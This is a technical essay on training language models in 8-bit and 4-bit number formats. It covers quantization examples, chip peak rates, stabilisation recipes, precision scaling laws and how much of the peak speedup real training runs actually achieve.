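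The scale factors also take up space. MXFP4 shares one 8-bit scale factor among 32 numbers, for an average of 4.25 bits per number, while NVFP4 averages 4.5. NVFP4's E4M3 scale factors have a much narrower range than MXFP4's powers of two, so NVFP4 needs another scale factor, in FP32, for the whole tensor (the full array of numbers that a block belongs to). The extra factor takes almost no space, but finding the tensor's largest value requires reading the whole tensor from memory one more time.

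### A block quantized by hand

Engineers call this rounding to a shorter format quantization. To keep the example short, suppose that an MXFP4 block holds eight numbers and an NVFP4 block holds four, and that NVFP4's tensor-wide scale is 1. The invented data contain one outlier, a value much larger than its neighbors:

0.4, −1.1, 0.8, 2.25, −0.6, 1.3, 0.9, 18

Under the MXFP4 standard, the scale factor is the largest power of two that doesn't exceed the block's maximum, divided by the largest power of two in FP4. Here that is 16 ÷ 4 = 4. Dividing by 4 gives

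0.1, −0.275, 0.2, 0.5625, −0.15, 0.325, 0.225, 4.5

which round to the FP4 values 0, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 and 4. Four of the eight numbers have become zero. Multiplying by 4 again gives the values that the chip will effectively use, in the second column of the table below.

NVFP4 splits the data into two blocks and divides each block's maximum by 6 to get its scale factor. The first block has a scale factor of 2.25 ÷ 6 = 0.375 and FP4 values of 1, −3, 2 and 6. The second has a scale factor of 18 ÷ 6 = 3 and FP4 values of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 6.

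| Original | MXFP4 result | NVFP4 result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.375 |
| −1.1 | −2 | −1.125 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2.25 | 2 | 2.25 |
| −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 16 | 18 |
| **Total error** | **6.55** | **1.5** |

The outlier causes most of the error. If the last number were 1.8 instead of 18, the MXFP4 scale factor would be 0.5, no number would become zero, and the total error on the other seven would fall from 4.55 to 0.9. NVFP4 confines the problem to a smaller block, so the first four numbers barely change, but −0.6 still becomes zero.

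The finer scale factor helps separately. Two blocks of four with power-of-two scales would have a total error of 4.7, so the smaller blocks account for a minority of the improvement here. (The example flatters NVFP4 a little, because both of its scale factors happen to be exact in E4M3. Usually they need rounding as well.)

A power-of-two scale can miss the ideal value by nearly a factor of two. NVIDIA's engineers give the example of a block whose maximum is just above 3. The ideal scale factor is just above 0.5. If the software rounds it up to 1, as they prefer, the maximum is rounded to 3 and the block never uses the values 4 and 6. The standard's rule rounds the scale down instead, which can push the largest number past 6 and cut it off. NVFP4 scales the largest number in each block close to 6 and keeps it at nearly 8-bit precision.

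Outliers are common. Chen and colleagues recorded 10,752 tensors from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, including its weights, its gradients (the corrections that training applies to the weights) and the signals between its layers. For each tensor, they divided the largest magnitude in a block by the block's typical magnitude (its root mean square). In about a quarter of cases, this ratio was above 12 when a block covered a whole row of the tensor, above 3.0 for blocks of 32 values and above 2.4 for blocks of 16. Moving from whole rows to blocks of 32 therefore brings most of the benefit, and going from 32 to 16 adds less. Only training experiments can show whether a model can learn from numbers this rough.

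### Peak rates by format

The table below gives dense peak rates in trillions of FLOP/s. The 16-bit rates for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips come from Epoch AI.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | FP8 ÷ BF16 | FP4 ÷ FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 2.0 | – |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2,200 | 4,400* | 8,800* | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2,500 | 5,000* | 15,000* | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500† | 35,000† | 4.4 | 2.0 |
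| AMD MI355X | 2,500† | 5,000† | 10,000† | 2.0 | 2.0 |

\* These are the BF16 rates multiplied by the ratios that NVIDIA gives for the GB200 and GB300, which pair the same generations of GPU with a general-purpose processor.
† These are the manufacturers' ratings, rounded. Rubin's are preliminary, and its FP4 figure is for training.

The H100 gains nothing from FP4 because it has no FP4 circuits. On the B200 and the MI355X, each halving of the width doubles the rate, which is the usual pattern. NVIDIA raised the B300's FP4 rate by 70% over the B200 but its BF16 rate by only 14%, so FP4 runs three times as fast as FP8. On Rubin, the rate more than doubles between 16 and 8 bits instead, because NVIDIA widened only the units for the shorter formats. Blackwell chips run 6-bit formats at the same rate as 8-bit ones, so dropping from 8 bits to 6 saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic.

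Advertised figures can be much higher than these, because they often assume sparsity. Comparing a B200's sparse FP4 rate with its dense BF16 rate makes FP4 look eight times as fast, when the real ratio is four. For Rubin, NVIDIA has published separate FP4 figures for training (35,000 trillion FLOP/s) and inference (50,000 trillion FLOP/s). Estimates of training compute should use the training figure.

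Peak FLOP per joule, calculated by dividing these rates by the chips' rated power, has recently risen faster in FP8 than in BF16. From the H100 to Rubin at its 1,800 W setting, it rose from 2.8 × 10^12 to 9.7 × 10^12 in FP8, a factor of 3.4, compared with 1.6 in BF16. The FP8 gain is about 36% a year over four years, or 28% at the 2,300 W setting, close to the 34% a year that Pilz and colleagues found for 16-bit arithmetic before 2025. Developers who train in 8 bits have therefore seen the old trend roughly continue, while it has slowed sharply for those who still use 16.

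These ratios probably exaggerate the energy saved per operation. Chen and colleagues' model suggests that halving a number's width roughly halves the energy, so Rubin's 4.4-fold increase from BF16 to FP8 must come partly from 16-bit circuits that leave some of the chip's power unused.

If an observer knows which chips a site has but not which format it trains in, the range of possible training compute is much wider for newer chips. The choice of format can change the peak rate by a factor of two on an H100, four on a B200, six on a B300 and almost nine on Rubin.

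## What happens to a model trained in 8 or 4 bits

A developer can use those higher rates only if the model still learns well with less precise numbers. Published experiments suggest that 8-bit training lowers quality very little. Training in 4 bits also works if engineers keep the most sensitive parts of the network in higher-precision formats, but the resulting model is slightly worse than one trained in 16 bits. Closing that gap takes extra computation, which cancels part of the gain in speed.

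Engineers judge the result mainly by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). To compare two formats, they train the same model on the same data once in each. The loss gap is how much higher the low-precision run's loss is, as a percentage.

### Three matrix products

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by a matrix. Training such a layer takes three matrix products:

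1. In the forward pass, the layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and passes the outputs on. At the end of the network they become a prediction.
2. The prediction error then travels back through the network. Each layer multiplies the incoming error signal by its weights, which gives the signal for the layer before it. Engineers call this signal the activation gradient.
3. The layer also multiplies the error signal by its original inputs. This gives the weight gradient, the correction to the layer's own weights.

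Each of the three products takes about two operations per weight per token, so a training run takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. *Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if FP4 runs twice as fast as FP8, switching only the forward pass to FP4 speeds up training by a factor of 1.2, and switching only the two backward products speeds it up by a factor of 1.5. The full speedup of 2 requires switching all three products.

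The main 8-bit and 4-bit recipes therefore quantize the inputs to all three products. The results come out in 16 or 32 bits. The software keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32 because each step changes a weight by a tiny fraction of its value, and a short format would round most of those changes away.

Gradients are harder to represent in 8 or 4 bits than weights, and many are so small that they round to zero. The model can adapt to rounded weights because it trains with them, and its gradients account for the rounding. But if rounding biases the gradients themselves in one direction, the error accumulates over thousands of steps.

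### How engineers keep 4-bit training stable

Stochastic rounding removes the bias that ordinary rounding can introduce. Suppose a gradient, after scaling, is 0.2 at every step. The nearest FP4 value is 0, so ordinary rounding always gives 0 and the weight never changes. Stochastic rounding instead rounds up or down at random, with the closer value more likely. In this case the result is 0 with 60% probability and 0.5 with 40% probability, so the average is 0.2. Over 1,000 steps, the rounded gradients add up to about 200, which matches the true total, with a standard deviation of about 8.

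Stochastic rounding increases the error on each individual number. In NVIDIA's tests on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, applying it to the gradients stabilized training, but applying it to the weights or layer inputs made the model diverge, meaning its loss rose instead of falling.

Hadamard rotation reduces outliers by multiplying a short row of numbers by a matrix of +1s and −1s, scaled so that the sum of the row's squares stays the same. For example, a 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix turns 0.4, −0.6, 0.2 and 12 into 6.0, −5.4, −6.2 and 6.4 by adding and subtracting them in four different combinations and halving the results. No outlier remains, so one scale factor suits all four numbers. If the software rotates both inputs to a matrix product in matching ways, the rotations cancel and the product changes only by rounding error.

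The same arithmetic can also create an outlier, by combining four numbers of similar size that have an unlucky pattern of signs. NVIDIA's engineers therefore flip some signs at random before rotating. They rotate 16 numbers at a time, and only for the weight gradient. When they rotated the inputs to the other two products, the 1.2-billion-parameter model got worse, perhaps because rotation adds some rounding error.

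Weights need another precaution because they are used in two of the products. The forward pass sums along the rows of the weight matrix and the backward pass along its columns, and each block of weights that shares a scale factor has to run in the direction of the sum. The same weight can then round to different values in the two passes, so the backward pass computes corrections for a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction. NVIDIA's recipe avoids this by using 16 × 16 blocks for weights, which are the same in both directions.

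These measures are not enough if every linear layer runs in FP4. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* recommends keeping about 15% of the linear layers in a format with more bits, most of them at the end of the network, where rounding causes the largest errors in the weight gradients. The attention calculations, which relate tokens to one another, and the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back also stay in 16 or 32 bits, so a "4-bit" run does much of its computation in other formats.

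### DeepSeek-V3 and 8-bit training

According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), NVIDIA's software had supported FP8 training for some time before any large open-source model used it. The first was DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024.

DeepSeek's engineers ran all three matrix products in FP8. They gave a separate scale factor to each group of 128 layer inputs and each 128 × 128 block of weights. Earlier recipes used E5M2 for the gradients because of its wider range. Scaling in small groups made range less of a problem, so DeepSeek used the more precise E4M3 throughout.

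*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) found that the matrix units of the H800, a variant of the H100, kept only about 14 bits when adding up FP8 products. In a test where each result was the sum of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. To work around this, DeepSeek's software moved the partial sums to the chip's ordinary units after every 128 products and finished the addition there in FP32.

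To measure the effect on quality, DeepSeek trained two earlier models, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, in both FP8 and BF16. Each run covered about a trillion tokens. The loss gap stayed below 0.25%, which DeepSeek considers within the random variation of training. DeepSeek may overestimate that variation, since final losses differed by only about 0.06% when NVIDIA researchers later repeated runs of two other models. But 0.25% is an upper limit, and the actual gap may have been much smaller.

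Some researchers doubted that 8-bit training was ready. A later revision of *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) cites DeepSeek's custom software as evidence that earlier FP8 methods were not stable enough to save money. It also calls for thorough testing of new methods to check that they work beyond the models and settings used to develop them.

By September 2025, NVIDIA was describing FP8 training as "now widely adopted". NVIDIA has trained in FP8 using both DeepSeek's method and its own, but it trained Nemotron 3 Nano, a small model, on 25 trillion tokens in BF16.

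### Four bits, from 12 billion to 550 billion parameters

In 2025, NVIDIA also ran the most direct test of 4-bit training, comparing a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 with the same model trained in FP8. The NVFP4 version kept 16% of its linear layers in BF16. The loss gap was under 1% for most of the run, then widened to slightly more than 1.5% near the end, as the learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update) was gradually reduced.

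The two models did almost equally well on tests. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did slightly better on the math average but worse on coding, where it scored 56.7% and the FP8 model 59.5%. NVIDIA's engineers think the coding result may be noise.

Switching all three products to BF16 for the last 18% of the run eliminated the gap. Switching only the forward pass over that period reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5% and moved just 6% of the run's computation out of FP4. So although gradients are the main threat to stability, most of the remaining gap in this model came from the forward pass.

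*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a much larger run. NVIDIA trained a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the weights, on 25 trillion tokens. About 12 billion of its 120 billion parameters are active for any one token, and only these count towards the training compute of about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Nemotron 3 Super's training in NVFP4 was stable, but more and more of its weight gradients became exactly zero, reaching 7% of all parameters by the end. To find out why, NVIDIA's engineers trained the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano on a trillion tokens in both NVFP4 and BF16. The NVFP4 version had about three times as many zeros. Many of the same gradients were tiny but not zero in BF16, and the number of zeros returned to normal when the engineers switched a partly trained NVFP4 model back to BF16, so NVFP4 was discarding small corrections. It is less clear how much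 that matters, because the BF16 version developed just as many zeros later in its training. The engineers also tried moving Nemotron 3 Super to an 8-bit format after 19 trillion tokens. Its loss improved but its test scores didn't, so they kept NVFP4 to the end.

The largest 4-bit training run that NVIDIA knows of is for its own Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters (55 billion active) and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. The standard formula, 6 × active parameters × tokens, gives 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for Llama 3.1 405B and a fiftieth of its estimate for Grok 3, well short of the largest training runs. NVIDIA kept the final 15% of the layers, the attention layers and several other parts in higher-precision formats.

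*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compares its NVFP4 model with copies switched to BF16 partway through training, because a full BF16 run would have been very expensive. The engineers copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each copy on a further 74 billion tokens in BF16. On average, the NVFP4 model's loss was less than 0.4% higher than that of the copies.

This is weaker evidence than the 12-billion-parameter comparison. Each copy had learned almost everything in FP4 and then had less than half a percent of the run to recover. In the first two copies the gap was still growing, from just under 0.3% at the start to about 0.33% at the end. In the third it shrank to 0.03%, but only because both versions had started to diverge. A model trained in BF16 from the beginning might have been more than 0.4% better.

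Nemotron 3 Ultra diverged twice. The first time, after about 8 trillion tokens, it diverged because the engineers had switched from FP32 to BF16 for adding up the output layer's gradients, to save time. BF16 has only seven mantissa bits, so a total doesn't change when a number less than about 1/256 as large is added to it. Nemotron 3 Ultra also learns to predict tokens further ahead, and NVIDIA gives those predictions a small weight, so their gradients were effectively lost from the sum. The engineers solved the problem by going back to an earlier copy of the model and to FP32.

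NVIDIA hasn't explained the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 didn't prevent it, so FP4 arithmetic was probably not the immediate cause. FP4 could still have contributed, since the model had learned its weights in that format up to then. The engineers went back to the 15-trillion-token point, started shrinking the corrections to the weights early and ended the run at 20 trillion.

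### Which parts of the recipe matter

Researchers disagree about which of these techniques 4-bit training needs. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov et al., 2026) compares several recipes on a dense 8-billion-parameter model and on Nemotron 3 Nano, which has about 32 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active. The researchers trained both models on up to a trillion tokens and compared the results with full BF16 runs.

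A combination called Mosaic gave the best results. It replaces stochastic rounding of the gradients with a method that rotates the numbers at random and then rescales each block. The individual errors are smaller and still average out. For the other inputs, Mosaic chooses between two scale factors for each block. It also rotates the inputs to both backward products and drops the square blocks.

Mosaic finished with a loss gap of less than 1.2% on the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.81% on Nemotron 3 Nano. The gaps for NVIDIA's 2025 recipe were larger by 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points, respectively. Those differences are several times larger than the variation between repeated runs, so Mosaic does seem to be better, at least on these models.

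But even Mosaic failed when every linear layer was in FP4. The 8-billion-parameter model trained normally at first but diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. In earlier research, a similar recipe had worked on small models with no layers in higher precision. Agrusa and colleagues conclude that better rounding isn't enough for the sensitive layers.

Their results also show that short experiments can mislead. The ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and the weaker ones often looked better at first. Much of the research on FP4 uses smaller models and less data than this. The large runs all come from NVIDIA, which sells the chips and has an interest in showing that 4-bit training works.

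### Precision scaling laws

Researchers have tried to predict the cost of low precision with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. A common one gives the loss as

L = A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens and the other letters are fitted constants. The loss falls as the model and its data grow, but never below E.

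Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits, P. They trained 465 small language models and found that rounding has much the same effect as removing parameters. A model with N parameters performs as if it had only

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube appears because they rounded three things: the weights, the layer inputs and part of the attention calculation. They also assumed that the cost of each operation is proportional to P, so a training run costs (6/16) × N × D × P in units of 16-bit operations.

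Together, the two formulas give a best precision. For a given effective size and amount of data, cost is proportional to P ÷ (1 − e^(−P/γ))³, which is lowest when P is about 1.9 times γ. The size of the budget makes no difference. Kumar and colleagues put the optimum at 7 to 8 bits, and said that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large. Setting γ to 4 roughly reproduces both results:

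| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Parameters needed, relative to 16 bits | Cost for the same loss, relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 65% | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 25% | 3.7 | 0.94 |

On these numbers, moving from 16 bits to 8 saves about a quarter of the compute, but going from 8 to 4 loses most of that saving. If the developer can't make the model larger, the optimal number of bits for a small model trained on a lot of data rises as the data grows.

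Kumar and colleagues fitted the law to integer formats and tested it on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on up to 26 billion tokens and rounded only in the forward pass. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that it predicted losses poorly, particularly at low precision. With the better rounding method in *QuEST* (2025), models did best at about 4 bits, so the 7-to-8-bit optimum depends as much on the rounding methods of 2024 as on neural networks.

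Castro and colleagues' scaling law treats the forward and backward passes separately. Rounding in the forward pass multiplies N by an efficiency factor between 0 and 1, as if the model were smaller. Rounding in the backward pass does the same to D, as if there were less data. The developer can then weigh each loss against the gain in speed. If the forward pass is in FP8, moving the backward pass to FP4 makes training 1.5 times as fast, so the model can process 1.5 times as many tokens in the same time. The move is worthwhile as long as the data efficiency is above 1 ÷ 1.5, or 67%.

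Castro and colleagues calculate that FP4, with their own MXFP4 method, would have been the best choice for models like Meta's Llama 3. But they fitted the scaling law to models of 30 million to 200 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation. They also assumed that FP8 loses nothing.

A fixed efficiency factor may not be the right description either. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* reports that beyond a certain amount of data, more data makes a low-precision model worse. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model showed no sign of such a limit after more than 800 tokens per parameter. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a mathematical study of a simplified training process with stochastic rounding, finds that where rounding happens can change the exponent of the scaling law. In that case, the penalty would depend on the size of the run, and small experiments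 would give the wrong value for large runs.

### From a loss gap to lost compute

Closing a loss gap of even 1% can take a lot of computation. The extra data that a low-precision run needs to match a higher-precision one is its token overhead. When NVIDIA compared two 4-bit formats by training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, the loss was about 1.5% higher than in BF16 with NVFP4 and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 1.36 trillion tokens to match the NVFP4 model's loss, so closing a gap of one percentage point took 36% more data.

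The table below applies this exchange rate to each published gap, assuming that the loss falls as a small power of the number of tokens, L ∝ D^(−κ). A run with a loss gap of g then needs (1 + g)^(1/κ) times as much data to close the gap. NVIDIA's measurement implies that κ is about 0.032, so doubling the data lowers the loss by only about 2%.

| Run | Compared with | Loss gap | Implied token overhead |
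|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's FP8 trials | BF16 | below 0.25% | below 8% |
| 12B model in NVFP4 | FP8 | about 1.5% | about 60% |
| Same model, forward pass in BF16 for the last 18% | FP8 | about 0.5% | about 17% |
| 8B model, Mosaic | BF16 | below 1.2% | below 45% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, Mosaic | BF16 | below 0.81% | below 28% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra in NVFP4 | short BF16 branches | below 0.4% | below 13% |

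These overheads are rough because they all rest on one experiment with one model. The rate is probably worse for longer runs, because the loss gets closer to its floor and each extra token helps less. The 12-billion-parameter model had already seen ten times as much data as the one NVIDIA used to measure the rate, so its true overhead could be well above 60%. But a developer who plans ahead can make the model larger instead of only adding data, which may take less compute.

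Training in FP4 is still faster than in FP8 even if it takes 60% more operations. A B200 runs FP4 twice as fast as FP8, so the run finishes in 80% of the time. On a B300, where FP4 is three times as fast, it takes just over half the time. These figures assume that the whole run speeds up as much as the peak rate does. For 8-bit training, the token overhead hardly matters, because the peak rate is at least double that of BF16.

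The near-identical test scores of the 12-billion-parameter models don't rule out a loss of compute, because such tests are too noisy. Agrusa and colleagues trained each of their models three times with the same recipe, and the MMLU-Pro scores differed by 6% on one model and 10% on the other. Variation that large could easily mask a compute loss of a third.

Anyone who counts operations also has to allow for any extra tokens that lower precision requires. If a 4-bit run needs 1.6 times as many tokens as an 8-bit run to produce an equally good model, then 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 4 bits is equivalent to 10^26 FLOP at 8 bits.

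### What closed laboratories use

Companies that don't release their models disclose less about their training formats. Epoch AI assumes that most of them now train in 8 bits, but this is an informed guess, and NVIDIA says "widely adopted" without identifying the users. Outsiders can't be sure which format a developer uses unless it has said so.

You can't reliably tell from a model's published files what precision it was trained in. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Super in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions, all made from one model trained mostly in NVFP4. A developer can also change formats partway through a run, as NVIDIA did in its experiments.

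A site with only H100s can't train faster than the FP8 rate, because H100s lack FP4 circuits. At a site with Blackwell or Rubin chips, anyone estimating an upper bound on training compute has to assume FP4 for most of the run, since NVIDIA has shown that this works up to at least 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

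## How much of the peak gain reaches a training run

Moving from FP8 to FP4 doubles a B200's peak rate, but in published tests it has made training only about 10% to 40% faster. Part of the gain is lost within each training step because FP4 speeds up the matrix products and little else. The extra tokens that FP4 training needs reduce the gain further.

### The parts of a step that don't speed up

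In a training step, the chips process one batch of data and update the weights once. Besides computing the matrix products of the linear layers, they calculate attention, rescale the signals between layers to a stable range, read and write memory, and exchange results with each other. FP4 leaves most of this other work as slow as before and adds more, because the chips also have to scale, round and rotate the numbers.

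Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose an FP8 step takes 10 seconds, 6 of them for matrix products. If FP4 halves those 6 seconds, the step takes 3 + 4 = 7 seconds and the speedup is 1.43. If quantization adds half a second, the speedup drops to 1.33. Even infinitely fast matrix products couldn't raise the speedup above 2.5, because the other 4 seconds would remain.

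In an example NVIDIA published for Llama 3.1 8B, switching the inputs of the attention calculation from BF16 to FP8 made that calculation up to 1.3 times as fast but the whole run only 5% faster. By Amdahl's law, attention took about a fifth of the run time before the switch.

The layers that stay in BF16 for stability reduce the gain further. Agrusa and colleagues kept the last 15% of the network in that format. If the linear layers take 100 seconds in BF16 on a B200, they take 50 seconds in FP8. With 15% of them in BF16 and the rest in FP4, they take 15 + 21 = 36 seconds, which is 1.4 times as fast as FP8, compared with 2 times at peak rates. On a B300, the gain is 1.7 instead of 3. On Rubin, where BF16 is much slower relative to FP8 and FP4, the mixture would be slightly slower than using FP8 throughout. Developers would have to run the sensitive layers in FP8 instead, which would raise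 the gain to about 1.7.

*UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measured how much such precautions reduce throughput on a GB200. With rotation and 16 of 112 linear layers in BF16, an 8-billion-parameter model processed 3,212 tokens per second. Without rotation and with all 112 layers in FP4, it processed 3,894, or 21% more. The test timed only the forward and backward passes, so the difference would be smaller in a full training step.

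Communication takes a larger share of training time as clusters grow. According to MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave trained a DeepSeek-V3 benchmark in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GB300 chips and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. Four times as many chips gave only 2.7 times the speed, which CoreWeave calls "near-linear". Communication may not explain all of the shortfall, since larger clusters usually process bigger batches, which can require more data to reach the same quality. Faster arithmetic increases communication's share further, because the chips finish calculating sooner but wait just as long for the network.

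### AMD's test of 4-bit training

In *Pretraining Large Language Models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) measured both the gain in speed and the token overhead. The researchers, from AMD and Pennsylvania State University, trained Llama 3.1 8B on AMD's MI355X chips, whose FP4 peak is twice their FP8 peak. They followed the rules of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality.

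The researchers used FP8 for all three matrix products in their baseline. They then switched the products to MXFP4 in stages and counted the extra tokens the model needed to reach the target. At each stage, they also tried three ways to stabilize training.

| Products in MXFP4 | No stabilizer | Stochastic rounding | Random rotation | Fixed rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 8–9% | 8–9% | 8–9% | 8–9% |
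| Forward pass and activation gradient | 10–11% | 10–11% | 10–11% | 10–11% |
| All three | 26–27% | did not converge | did not converge | 8–9% |

Quantizing the weight gradient caused most of the token overhead, raising it from 10–11% to 26–27%. A fixed Hadamard rotation brought the overhead down to 8–9%. Cim and colleagues think outliers cause systematic errors within the blocks, so a fixed rotation helps by spreading the outliers out, while random methods only add noise.

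That conflicts with NVIDIA's recipe, which depends on stochastic rounding and random sign flips. The difference may come from the formats, since NVFP4 has smaller blocks and finer scale factors than MXFP4. Cim and colleagues warn that a method that works in one setting may fail in another. In their own results with the fixed rotation, quantizing all three products unexpectedly took fewer extra tokens than quantizing two. They don't explain this, and it may just be variation between runs.

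With the fixed rotation, training steps ran 20% faster than in FP8. Amdahl's law gives the same speedup if only a third of the FP8 run's time went to work that FP4 made twice as fast. The true share was probably higher, because quantization offset some of the gain. Including the extra tokens, the whole run was 9–10% faster.

These runs were short. Lambda's *MLPerf Training v5.1* reports that eight B200s completed the same benchmark in less than 100 minutes. Even at their full FP8 peak, they could have processed only about 4 billion tokens in that time. Agrusa and colleagues' results suggest that this is too short for a reliable comparison, so an overhead of 8–9% may not hold for a full-length run.

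### The effective multiplier

The time a run takes is the number of tokens divided by the tokens processed per second. Suppose an FP8 run needs D tokens and processes R per second, so it takes D ÷ R seconds. If FP4 multiplies the throughput by g but has a token overhead of o, the FP4 run takes D × (1 + o) ÷ (R × g) seconds. Dividing the first time by the second gives

effective multiplier = g ÷ (1 + o)

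For AMD's run this is 1.20 ÷ 1.085 = 1.11, slightly above the 9–10% that Cim and colleagues report, probably because of rounding. Without the rotation, the same throughput would give 1.20 ÷ 1.265 = 0.95, so the FP4 run would finish later than the FP8 one.

FP4 saves time only if its throughput gain exceeds its token overhead, which is a problem for long runs. With a throughput gain of 1.4 and the 60% overhead implied for NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model, the multiplier would be 1.4 ÷ 1.6 = 0.88, and FP8 would have been the better choice. With the 17% overhead implied when the forward pass switched to BF16 near the end, the multiplier would be almost 1.2.

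The effective multiplier is for estimating how good a model a site could train. An estimate of how many operations the site performs should use only the throughput gain.

### Why larger claims shrink

NVIDIA's *NVFP4 Trains with Precision of 16-Bit and Speed and Efficiency of 4-Bit* reports a sevenfold speedup from Hopper (the H100's generation) to Blackwell Ultra (the B300's). The figure covers only matrix products, and NVIDIA didn't publish a power measurement with it. NVIDIA also doesn't say which format the Hopper chip used, but it was probably FP8, since a B300's FP4 peak is 7.6 times an H100's FP8 peak and 15 times its BF16 peak. The factor of 7.6 is the product of about 2.5 from the newer chip and 3 from the change of format.

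Tests that include more of the training process show smaller gains. *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026) timed a single layer of a network modified so that it doesn't need rotation. On a GB200, NVFP4 was 3.3 to 3.6 times as fast as BF16 at the largest widths, close to the peak ratio of 4. *Quartet II* (2026) timed complete training steps on eight B200s, where the speedup over BF16 rose from 1.48 times for a model with 3.3 billion parameters to 1.68 times for one with 11 billion. Larger models gain more because matrix-product work grows with the square of the layer width, while much of the other work grows only in proportion to the width.

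MLPerf results also include the token overhead, because every entry has to reach the same quality. In the round of June 2025, version 5.0, NVIDIA trained in FP8. Its entries in version 5.1, that November, were the first to use FP4, with the last few steps in FP8 to recover accuracy. NVIDIA compares its results on Llama 3.1 405B, all with 512 chips:

| Chip | Format | MLPerf version | Speed relative to H100 |
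|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | FP8 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| GB200 | FP8 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| GB200 | NVFP4 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| GB300 | NVFP4 | 5.1 | 4.2 |

The GB200's improvement between the two rounds is the best available evidence on FP4 in a large model. NVIDIA reports an improvement of up to 1.4 times and attributes it to both FP4 and better software, so FP4 alone contributed less. The benchmark is also much shorter than a real training run. NVIDIA's fastest entry in version 5.1 finished in 10 minutes on 5,120 chips. Even at their full FP4 peak, those chips would have performed less than a thousandth of the operations that Meta used to train the original model.

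Lambda made a cleaner comparison on a smaller model, running Llama 3.1 8B in FP8 and FP4 on the same eight B200s. It reports an average speedup of 13% from FP4 over ten trials. Its table lists 86.22 minutes for FP8 and 99.21 for FP4, which must be the wrong way round if FP4 was faster. With the times swapped, FP4 takes 13% less time, a speedup of 1.15x.

MLCommons (2026), the consortium that runs the benchmark, reports that entrants were using several FP4 recipes by version 6.0, in June 2026. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) reports that AMD's Llama 3.1 8B result improved by 13% on the MI355X and 11% on the MI350X after a move from FP8 to MXFP4, though those gains include other software improvements. On a fine-tuning test, which adapts an existing model to a new task, MXFP4 alone didn't reach the target quality, so AMD's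 engineers switched to FP8 partway through.

Many companies stayed with FP8 in that round even on chips that support FP4. They include Dell and Scitix on NVIDIA's chips and Vultr on AMD's.

| Test | Change | Speedup | What it timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Hopper to Blackwell Ultra in FP4 | 7 | Matrix products |
| *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* | BF16 to NVFP4 | 3.3–3.6 | One layer |
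| *Quartet II* | BF16 to NVFP4 | 1.48–1.68 | Training steps |
| Cim and colleagues | FP8 to MXFP4 | 1.20 | Training steps |
| NVIDIA, 405B model | FP8 to NVFP4, plus new software | up to 1.4 | Whole benchmark run |
| Lambda, 8B model | FP8 to NVFP4 | 1.15 | Whole benchmark run |
| Arunachalam and colleagues, 8B model | FP8 to MXFP4, plus new software | 1.11–1.13 | Whole benchmark run |
| Cim and colleagues, 8B model | FP8 to MXFP4 | 1.09–1.10 | Whole benchmark run |

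All of these are gains in speed per chip. None of them rests on measured power.

### Utilization falls as the peak rises

When a lower-precision format doubles the peak rate but less than doubles training speed, utilization falls. A run that reaches 40% of the BF16 peak and becomes 1.4 times as fast in FP8 reaches only 28% of the FP8 peak, so a compute estimate that still assumes 40% utilization is about 43% too high.

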